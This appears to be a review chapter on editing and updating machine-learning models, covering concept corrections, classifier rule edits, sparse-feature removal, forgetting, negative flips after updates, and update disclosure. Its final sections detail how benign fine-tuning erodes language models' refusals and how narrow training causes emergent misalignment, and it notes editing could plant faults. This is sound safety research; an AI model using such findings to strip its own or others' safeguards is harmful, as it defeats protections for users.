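Real users make fewer corrections than simulated users, and the benefits are smaller. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to each diagnose ten skin images with a concept model's help. Only seven changed any concepts, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice, and 23 of the 52 who could change concepts did so.

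Seeing the concepts made people agree with the model more often but did not make them significantly more accurate. Agreeing more often can also mean accepting more of the model's mistakes, and in the skin study the model was right on only 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues found that making corrections often increased people's trust in the model, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

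Larger studies have found more favourable results, with conditions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with 705 participants in total. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, helped by a model that was right on 80% of them. Their accuracy was 76% without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant. On the emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

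In the second study, people had to tell apart two species of sparrow. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve on a plain answer only when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and interact with the model. The last condition is hard to interpret, because people who choose to interact may also be more careful. One concept in the first study was whether an email has an "operational tone". Few people can easily recognise that, so a correction to it could easily be wrong.

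### Rewriting a rule inside an image classifier

Most neural networks have no curves or named concepts to edit, but a person can point to something in an image and specify what the network should treat it as. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) did this in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, using a rank-one change to one layer, much like ROME's. They wanted an image classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, so they marked the road in one photograph of a police van and covered it with a snow texture. They then edited the layer to respond to the snowy road as it had to the original one.

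This reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same image did not help. In another test, the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on household objects, which made a classifier identify them as iPods. An edit that mapped the word to a blank area fixed all of these errors. In larger tests with artificially altered images, editing with three examples from one class often cut errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors on the other classes than it fixed.

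Unlike the editor of an additive model, the editor here chooses the rule but can't list its effects, because the layer uses its new weights on every image. Santurkar and colleagues therefore looked for damage where they most expected it, in the 246 ImageNet test images that contained snow. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three images. This small drop is reassuring about snow, but an edit can also cause damage in images that nobody thinks to check. In the larger tests, they accepted edits that lowered overall accuracy by up to 0.25 percentage points, which would be a net loss of 125 images on ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

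The edit can also be a mistake even when it does exactly what the designer asked. Santurkar and colleagues warn against the edit when some classes can't be recognised without snow. They add that the same tool would make it easier for an attacker to plant a fault, such as one that affects a particular group of people.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Santurkar and colleagues' method requires a person to know what is wrong. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced a method called SHIFT for finding out. Individual units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that split a model's internal signal into many simpler features:

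x = Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is its strength on input x, which is zero for most features. The term b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part that the autoencoder does not capture. To remove a feature, the editor sets its strength to zero.

For the test, they used a language model with 70 million weights to train a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender. The researchers identified the 67 features that contributed most to its answers. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, and removed them. The table shows the results on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. "Matches gender" is how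 often the classifier's answer could be predicted from gender, and 50% would mean no connection.

| Classifier | Right profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed by hand, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
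| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Human judgement did as well on average as a selection based on gender labels, and better on the worst group. Unlike last-layer retraining, SHIFT needed no female professors or male nurses in the data. But the people who judged the features had built the gender bias into the test, so they knew what they might find. An editor who doesn't suspect a bias might keep the features that carry it. The autoencoders also left 1–15% of the signal's variance unexplained, and an unwanted cue could remain there unnoticed.

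Success also depends on how cleanly the autoencoder separates the unwanted cue from the useful ones. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a change to autoencoder training improved scores on a test derived from SHIFT by up to 11.8 points. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied SHIFT to a model with about 2 billion weights and used a language model instead of a person to judge the features. This makes the method practical for larger models, but the edit no longer depends on human judgement.

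Furby and colleagues describe an earlier study of a similar edit, in which participants chose concepts to remove from a model after its data had shifted. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing random ones and only slightly less well than fine-tuning.

### Whether edits to internal features last

A feature may not do what its label implies, even when the label is convincing. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an autoencoder can find exactly the right direction for a feature and still fail to activate it when the feature is present, in which case removing it would do nothing. But if removing a feature has no effect, that does not prove the label wrong, because the model may have a second way of computing the same thing, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out.

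An edit that works on the developer's own data can fail on new data. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tested 90 combinations of internal edits and models that predict how a visual scene will develop. On new data, 68 did worse than they had during development, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. Random edits of the same size had little effect, so the harm came from the chosen directions. An algorithm fitted these edits. People might choose more robust ones, but a person who inspects a few dozen examples of a feature could also be misled.

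Further training can also undo an edit. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues proposed removing unwanted concepts during fine-tuning instead of afterwards. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that picks a small set of features and discourages the model from strengthening them during training. It is meant to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Across six kinds of training data, the method reduced this misbehaviour by up to 95% without making the model worse at its task. With prolonged fine-tuning, however, the misbehaviour returned, apparently through other features or layers. A developer who relies on blocked features therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests after each further round of training, not just check that those features are still weak.

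## Lost abilities and new errors after an update

An update can improve a model on average and still make it worse for some users. The model may lose an ability that nobody retested, or fail on cases that the old version got right. People who learned when to trust the old version may then trust the new one where it is wrong.

### Why models forget, and two remedies

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the new examples, without accounting for errors on earlier tasks. Old and new tasks share many weights, so a training step that improves performance on the new task can reduce it on an old one. This is how the chest X-ray model from Maryland got worse on its own hospital's images while adapting to Boston's. A language model can stop refusing dangerous requests in the same way.

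The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of the old tasks into the new training data. Training then reduces the sum

L_new(θ′) + L_old(θ′),

where each L is the average error on one set of examples. A hospital that adapts its mammogram model to a new scanner could keep some images from the old scanner in the training set. Replay protects only the abilities that the stored examples exercise, and those who adapt a model often lack its original training data.

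Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to important weights instead:

L_new(θ′) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)².

Here Fᵢ estimates how strongly the model's outputs on the old task depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model f(x) = w₁w₂x, with w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = 0.001, the output is a million times more sensitive to w₂ than to w₁. F depends on the square of the sensitivity, so the penalty for the same change is a trillion times larger for w₂. A developer needs old data to calculate F but can then delete the data and keep one number per weight. The estimate becomes less reliable as the weights move away from θ, and a large λ can prevent the model from learning the new task.

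### Reinforcement learning and divergence

Another approach is to train the model on answers it produces itself, as reinforcement learning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on given answers. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded correct attempts and included no explicit penalty for moving away from the old model. The researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare the two methods at equal skill on the new task.

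Reinforcement learning left the language models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores, and they fell further as the model got better at the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model's outputs. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

where p(y) is the old model's probability of giving output y, q(y) is the new model's, and the sum runs over all outputs. They average D over inputs from the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any data from the old tasks.

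Suppose a model is shown a handwritten 4 and has to answer with any digit of the same parity, so every even digit is correct. The old model answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "7" with 0.2. Reinforcement learning might change these probabilities to 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, which keeps "4" three times as likely as "8". Supervised training on the label "8" might change them to 0.04, 0.92 and 0.04. Both new models are right 96% of the time, but D is 0.18 for the first and 1.64 for the second (using natural logarithms).

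The researchers used this parity task for their most detailed experiment. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, trained it further on digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted this decline. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.

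| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from old to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from new to old | 0.93 |
| Total change in the weights | 0.34 |
| Change in the weights, weighted by F | 0.58 |
| Change in internal signals | 0.52–0.55 |

The low scores for weight changes agree with the earlier evidence that the size of u is a poor guide to its effects. Elastic weight consolidation may still work, because a penalty can reduce forgetting even if the quantity it penalises predicts forgetting only loosely. Other researchers had suggested that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it appeared to change fewer weights because their usual number format rounded away the smallest changes. With a more precise format, the model performed the same but the pattern disappeared.

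The best evidence that divergence matters comes from an experiment that changed only the labels. For the parity task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would move the model least, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In language models, where nobody can calculate such labels, the evidence is a weaker correlation, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers also have no explanation for how divergence on a new task damages old abilities.

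### A less regular relation

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Supervised training on Countdown raised the 8-billion-weight Llama model's puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points, with no average loss on the other tasks.

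But divergence predicted forgetting less well. Across the models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. (Shenfeld and colleagues fitted curves, so their R² values are not directly comparable.) In some cases, higher divergence came with less forgetting. When the smallest Llama model was trained on general knowledge, using its own filtered answers produced a divergence of 39.3 and a loss of 34.6 points, while using a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and a loss of 28.9 points.

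Pooling the tasks probably weakened the correlation, because every method produced much larger divergences on Countdown. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the small Llama model without any average loss, whereas a small Qwen model lost 14 points at a divergence of only 3.0. Divergence looks useful for comparing training methods on one task, but a developer can't assume that an update below some universal limit is harmless.

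The two papers agree more closely on the value of a model's own answers, though how recent the answers are matters. Chen and colleagues had each model answer the training questions once, then trained it on the correct answers, which caused severe forgetting. There was little or no forgetting when they had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Generating new answers once per pass recovers much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without having to generate them at every step.

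The failure of the first procedure is surprising. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that discarding a model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. Training towards it should therefore disturb the model very little. One possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question, so repeated training favoured those answers over equally good ones.

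Models trained with reinforcement learning can forget too. In Chen and colleagues' simplified simulations, the model began to forget when the new task was very different from anything it already did. Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score each attempt. Neither paper tested language models with more than 8 billion weights.

### Counting negative flips

Average scores can also hide losses within a single task. Suppose developers test a model on the same 1,000 cases before and after an update. Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but 40 answers that were right are now wrong.

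| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases are negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the cases the old version got right, 40/800 = 5%. Some researchers divide by all the cases instead, which gives 4%, so published rates are not always comparable. The rate can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, because they are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 150.

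Real updates often have flip rates far above 5%. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights on six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the flip rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from an update to Mistral that raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 1.8 points but failed on 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved.

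Some of these flips occur because a model that guessed correctly before the update guesses wrongly after it. This may well have happened on one multiple-choice test, where the models scored only slightly above chance. A model can hardly pass programming tests by guessing, yet the flip rates there were still 10–25%.

Commercial models have the same problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared language models' grades of how well a passage answers a search query with human grades. Agreement improved from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, but the newer version wrongly graded 5.7% of the passages that the older one had graded correctly. The effect of an update also depended on the instructions. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, exact agreement on one dataset fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a single prompt but rose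 from 39.0% to 45.1% with a list of questions to check. A company therefore needs to retest its prompt on each new version, even if it has changed nothing else.

### Predicting flips and falling back to the old version

If a system could detect likely flips as they happened, it could send those cases to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for a usable signal, such as low confidence in the new version or a large difference between the two versions' probabilities. No signal worked best everywhere. Confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions. On programming tasks, prediction improved in seven of ten comparisons when they added a measure of how much the update had changed the new answer's probability. Combining several signals rarely beat the best one.

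The old model's low confidence predicted the flips fairly well on one multiple-choice test, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on programming, where AUCs were 0.44 to 0.70. How hard the cases were for the old model therefore doesn't fully explain the flips.

New errors are also much harder to predict in use than in a test, because a deployed system can't check whether the old answer was right. On the same multiple-choice test, the new version's confidence predicted new errors with an AUC of 0.82–0.85 on questions that the old version got right, but 0.59–0.63 on all questions. In the full set, low confidence may point to a question that both versions get wrong, and a changed answer may be a correction.

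This limits the value of falling back to the old version. In the example of 1,000 cases, sending a random 10% back would repair about 4 of the 40 flips but lose about 9 of the 90 improvements. A signal that catches 30% of the flips repairs 12, so it helps only if it gives up fewer than 12 improvements. Sheng and Lu tried a 10% fallback in three tests:

| Update and task | Flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
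|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The only gain was about three problems on a benchmark of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose them beforehand. The signals in the table require both versions to process every input, which adds to the running cost. The old version's test results also don't carry over directly to the cases it receives, because the signal is designed to select unusual ones.

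### Training a new version to make fewer new errors

Developers can instead try to prevent flips during training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that gain new categories. The old model recognised 500 of ImageNet's categories, and the new one had to learn all 1,000.

The method adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training. To classify a photograph from an old category correctly, the model must therefore learn to score that category above the new ones by a wider margin, which remains when the developers remove the bonus before use. The model also learns to match the outputs of the old version and of a reference model trained normally on all 1,000 categories, especially where those models are right.

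Negative flips fell from 9.15% to 6.09% of the test images from the old categories, or from about 12% to 8% of those that the old model had classified correctly. The overall error rate hardly changed, at 32.88% without the method and 32.76% with it, but the error rate on old categories fell from 28.40% to 24.68%. Since half of the test images are from old categories and half from new ones, the error rate on new categories must have risen from about 37% to 41%. The method therefore protects existing users partly by sacrificing accuracy for those who need the new categories. It also requires developers to train the extra reference model and tune the bonus for each dataset.

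The method can also help with smaller updates. When Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a pretrained model on another set of images, the method cut flips from 7.08% to 3.26% with almost no change in overall error.

### People who have learned when to trust a model

New errors do the most harm where people have stopped checking. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who made repeated decisions with a model's advice and gradually learned when to rely on it. The researchers updated the model after 75 rounds. According to Microsoft's account of the research, *Creating better AI partners*, the human-AI teams did worse after an update that broke people's expectations. Their performance later recovered as people learned how the new version behaved.

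The 1,000 cases show how a better model can produce a worse team. Suppose a doctor has learned exactly which 200 cases the old version gets wrong, handles those without its help and is right on 90% of them. Together they get 800 + 180 = 980 cases right. After the update, the doctor keeps the same habits, but the model now gets 40 of the 800 cases where the doctor relies on it wrong. The team therefore gets 760 + 180 = 940 right, 40 fewer than before. The model's 90 new correct answers don't help, because they are all in cases where the doctor ignores it. Once the doctor has learned the new pattern of errors, the total is 850 + 135 = 985, five more than before the update.

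Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility by the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. This is one minus the negative flip rate, or 95% in the example. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising new errors in the training objective, which lets a developer trade some accuracy for compatibility. That trade may be worthwhile when people consult a model every day and have learned what to expect from it. Even if a model has no human users, other software may depend on its old behaviour.

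### Update opacity

Users could adapt faster if they understood what had changed. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term update opacity for cases where even an expert can't tell why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. A doctor might get different diagnoses from the model for two patients with the same symptoms and history, one seen before an update and the other after it.

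The doctor can't safely assume that the newer version is right. In the example, exactly one version is right in 130 cases, and a doctor who always sided with the new version would be wrong in 40 of them, or 31%. Hatherley adds that tired users may defer to the latest version anyway.

Human experts also change their advice, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley still demands more of a model, because an expert can answer questions about a change of mind and a model can affect far more decisions at once. The second reason is stronger, since many patients never get to question the experts who write guidelines.

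Hatherley considers three remedies. Software could explain why two versions disagree, but such explanations only approximate what the models compute and may make users overconfident. Makers could issue a short report with each update, but this becomes impractical if updates are frequent, and the reports describe general changes, not the case at hand. Makers could also aim for compatibility between versions, though this would reduce accuracy somewhat. Measuring compatibility requires known right answers, which are hard to establish for a condition such as sepsis because it has no universally agreed definition among doctors.

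Readable models, such as the additive model for pneumonia, largely avoid the problem. Hatherley concludes that these models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better remedies exist.

### Disclosing changes above a threshold

Users would soon ignore a notice about every minor update. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, therefore propose telling them only about changes large enough to affect how they should use a system. The maker first chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, stability and performance for particular groups of patients. After each update, it compares the new values m(t) with the values m(t₀) at deployment, and discloses the update if

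Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε.

Δ measures distance, for instance as the sum of the absolute differences, and ε is the threshold. The rule applies to updates that leave the system within its approved limits. Larger changes would require a fresh assessment or a return to the old version.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that advises emergency doctors on whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait. After a scanner upgrade, the maker retrains the model, and its overall performance improves slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest showing doctors a short on-screen notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with details one click away and a full record for auditors. If a patient later comes to harm, the record would show whether the hospital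 had received the warning.

The rule can work only if the measurements include the flip rate, or the rate of each recommendation for each group of patients. If they include only overall accuracy, an update with 40 negative flips looks the same as one with none when both raise accuracy from 80% to 85%.

Comparing every update with the original deployment catches small changes that add up, but it can miss a change that users would notice. Suppose an update in March raises the share of elderly patients recommended for transfer from 30% to 40%, and an update in June lowers it to 31%. This comparison could trigger a notice in March but not in June, even though staff have had three months to get used to the higher rate. A second comparison, with the last version users were told about, would catch the June change.

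Ferrario and Hatherley leave choosing thresholds and testing notices to future work. Bansal and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to test notices. Researchers could give the same update to two groups, warn only one, and measure how far each group's performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

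## Loss of safety behaviour after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals even when none of the training examples involves a dangerous topic. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to solve maths problems will probably test the chatbot's maths but may not check whether it still refuses to explain how to build a weapon.

### How developers train and measure refusals

After pretraining, a model tends to answer a dangerous request much as it would any other, so developers train it to refuse. In supervised training, they pair dangerous requests with written refusals. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred one more likely. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 5,000 dangerous requests and 5,000 harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Without the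 harmless requests, a model may also refuse to say how to kill a computer process.

To measure compliance, researchers send the model a fixed list of dangerous requests, such as the 520 in the AdvBench benchmark, and usually have a judge model label the answers. The share of harmful answers is called the attack success rate, even when there is no attack. Some studies instead count answers that contain no refusal phrase, or have the judge score each answer from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

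These measures can give conflicting results. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuned model that used no refusal phrase in 94% of its answers, yet had an average harm score of only 2.47. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on all these measures, so researchers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses.

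### What ordinary training data can do

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on common, harmless datasets could weaken refusals, though less than fine-tuning on malicious data did.

Later studies have measured much larger losses. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6.2% of dangerous requests and scored 68.6% on the general knowledge test MMLU. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 7.3% and 74.3%.

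| Model and method | Harmful answers, 100 examples | Harmful answers, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every weight | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, every weight | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Llama's MMLU score after 5,000 examples was close to chance, so full fine-tuning with these settings badly damaged the model's general abilities as well as its refusals. Qwen after 100 examples is a clearer case of losing mainly safety behaviour, because its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points while its rate of harmful answers rose by 56 points.

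A model that gives no harmful answers before fine-tuning can still give many afterwards. Guo and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on 10,000 extra safety examples, which reduced its rate of harmful answers to 0%. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found almost no loss from ordinary Alpaca data. When they trained the same Llama model on 100 examples with LoRA, its harm score went from 1.01 to 1.00. This fits the LoRA results in the table, so the training method probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

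LoRA does not reliably preserve safety behaviour, however. Alssum and colleagues used it to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and the share of harmful answers afterwards depended on the task. It was 66.0% after training on school mathematics, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after judging whether film reviews were positive. They had themselves trained the model to refuse harmful requests, so a commercial model with more extensive safety training might lose less of its safety behaviour.

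Changes in safety also vary among medical models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. Safety improved in UltraMedical, got worse in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, and depended on model size in MedGemma.

The problem also affects models that take speech as input. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned Kimi-Audio on random samples of harmless spoken questions. Its rate of harmful answers was 4.6% before fine-tuning, 5.4% after training on a quarter of the dataset, 2.9% after half and 32.7% after three-quarters, so a low rate after one update would have been a poor predictor of the rate after the next. Training on the quarter of the dataset whose wording was closest to harmful requests produced the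 highest rate, 87.1%.

### Refusals that depend on the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Each token depends on those before it:

p(answer) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …,

where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of dangerous requests and always continues as it began. If fine-tuning lowers that 98% to 30%, the model will answer 70% of the requests, even if no later prediction has changed. Harmless training data could have this effect because nearly every answer in them starts by helping.

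Guo and colleagues tested how much a response's opening words matter by making fine-tuned models begin with a fixed apology. This cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version with 256. The opening words therefore explain much of the loss of safety behaviour, but not all of it.

### Task training that drifts into safety

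Learning mathematics should hardly affect refusals if the two depend on different directions in the weights. (A direction is a pattern of changes to many weights at once.) Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, estimate the damage to safety from a small update u as

damage ≈ ½ uᵀFu,

where the matrix F describes how strongly the model's safe answers depend on each direction. They found that a few directions account for most of this sensitivity. If d out of n directions are sensitive, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them, which is almost nothing in a model with billions of weights.

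Training moves the weights in a non-random direction that changes along the way. Suppose training increases a + a·s, where a is a weight the task needs, s is a weight safety depends on, and both start at zero. At first, changing s has no effect because a is zero. Once a has grown, increasing s also helps with the task, so training begins to change s. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to s², it grows as t⁴, so doubling a short training time multiplies the damage by about sixteen.

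Springer and colleagues proved a general version of this, which could explain why a model seems stable for a while and then fails quickly. The proof covers only early training and assumes that the task pushes the weights towards the sensitive directions, as it does in the example. Measuring that push in a large model would take too much computation, so they measured how much finished updates overlapped with the sensitive directions in two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. With full fine-tuning, the more harmful datasets generally produced more overlap, but with LoRA there was no clear relation. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their conditions, but the improvement with UltraMedical shows that those conditions don't always hold.

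A simpler theory is that safety is lost because some training examples push directly against it from the start. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. Llama's answers were still harmful 52.7% of the time when the examples were chosen by one measure of conflict and 66.7% by another, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Direct conflict can therefore make the loss worse but isn't necessary for it. This result is consistent with Springer and colleagues' account, in which an update can start out harmless and become harmful later.

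In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B throughout harmless fine-tuning. The weights moved steadily in the direction that training on harmful answers would have taken them. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of this movement, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. This pattern fits a delayed collapse in safety. However, training on harmful answers also teaches a model to follow instructions, so some of the shared movement may be unrelated to harm.

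### Recognising danger without refusing

Guo and colleagues propose that a fine-tuned model still recognises dangerous requests, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. They decoded the internal signal after each layer as if the model had to choose its first word there. In the fine-tuned model, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for words that begin a helpful answer rose earlier and further. Refusals also became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

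One of their experiments gives little evidence of where fine-tuning did the damage. They copied the last layer's output from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. But the model chooses its first word almost directly from that output, so the copy would have restored the preference wherever the damage was.

The model recovered easily, which is better evidence that it could still recognise danger. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0%, and after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. A model that had lost this ability would probably have needed more. The repair may also have made the model refuse too readily. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading, which would not reveal this.

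Audio models allow a cleaner test because fine-tuning usually leaves the part that processes sound unchanged. Roh and colleagues found that their models still detected harmful content after fine-tuning but stopped refusing it. They say that in text models, fine-tuning overwrites both abilities. However, Guo and colleagues' results suggest that text models can also stop refusing harmful content while still detecting it.

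### Learning to answer what the model used to refuse

Some harmless questions sound dangerous. A poison control centre might train a model to tell its staff how much paracetamol is lethal, which the original model may refuse to say. Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that such examples can teach a model to refuse fewer requests in general, including dangerous ones.

In the clearest test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained separately on four differently worded versions of the same 100 harmless examples, with identical answers. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the questions in the four versions. After training, its harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. Each score comes from a single training run, but the scores rose consistently with the refusal rate, which supports the explanation. Even with frequent refusals, the effect was much weaker when an obvious surface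 pattern marked the refused questions, apparently because the model could learn an exception for that pattern.

This explanation does not fit the losses from ordinary Alpaca data. Even among 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had singled out as risky, Llama refused only 2% before training. Harmless training probably weakens refusals in more than one way. A developer can check for the one described above before training by giving the original model the training questions and counting how many it refuses.

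### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also cause harm that has little to do with refusals. According to Roh and colleagues' summary, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, could make models misbehave broadly in up to half of cases. BLOCK-EM was designed to prevent this effect, which is called emergent misalignment. The training data in these cases are not harmless, but a company could collect bad medical advice or code with security holes without noticing.

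*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence of the effect across model families and sizes, even with a single rank-1 adapter. Researchers still disagree about why it spreads so widely, but the original model seems to play a part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the original model's internal signals on particular questions to predict how well-behaved a fine-tuned model's answers to them would be. They also tried different learning schedules but found no strong case of one that improved behaviour elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well.

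Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies had reported that a little further training could quickly reverse the misbehaviour, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. They also found that changes inside LoRA adapters that earlier researchers had linked to the misbehaviour did not consistently accompany it.

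Misbehaviour is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a study in which scores for identical answers changed substantially depending on the judge or threshold. The usual scores also don't distinguish misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, along with capability, coherence and refusals. It also pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to show how much of the change fine-tuning would have caused anyway.

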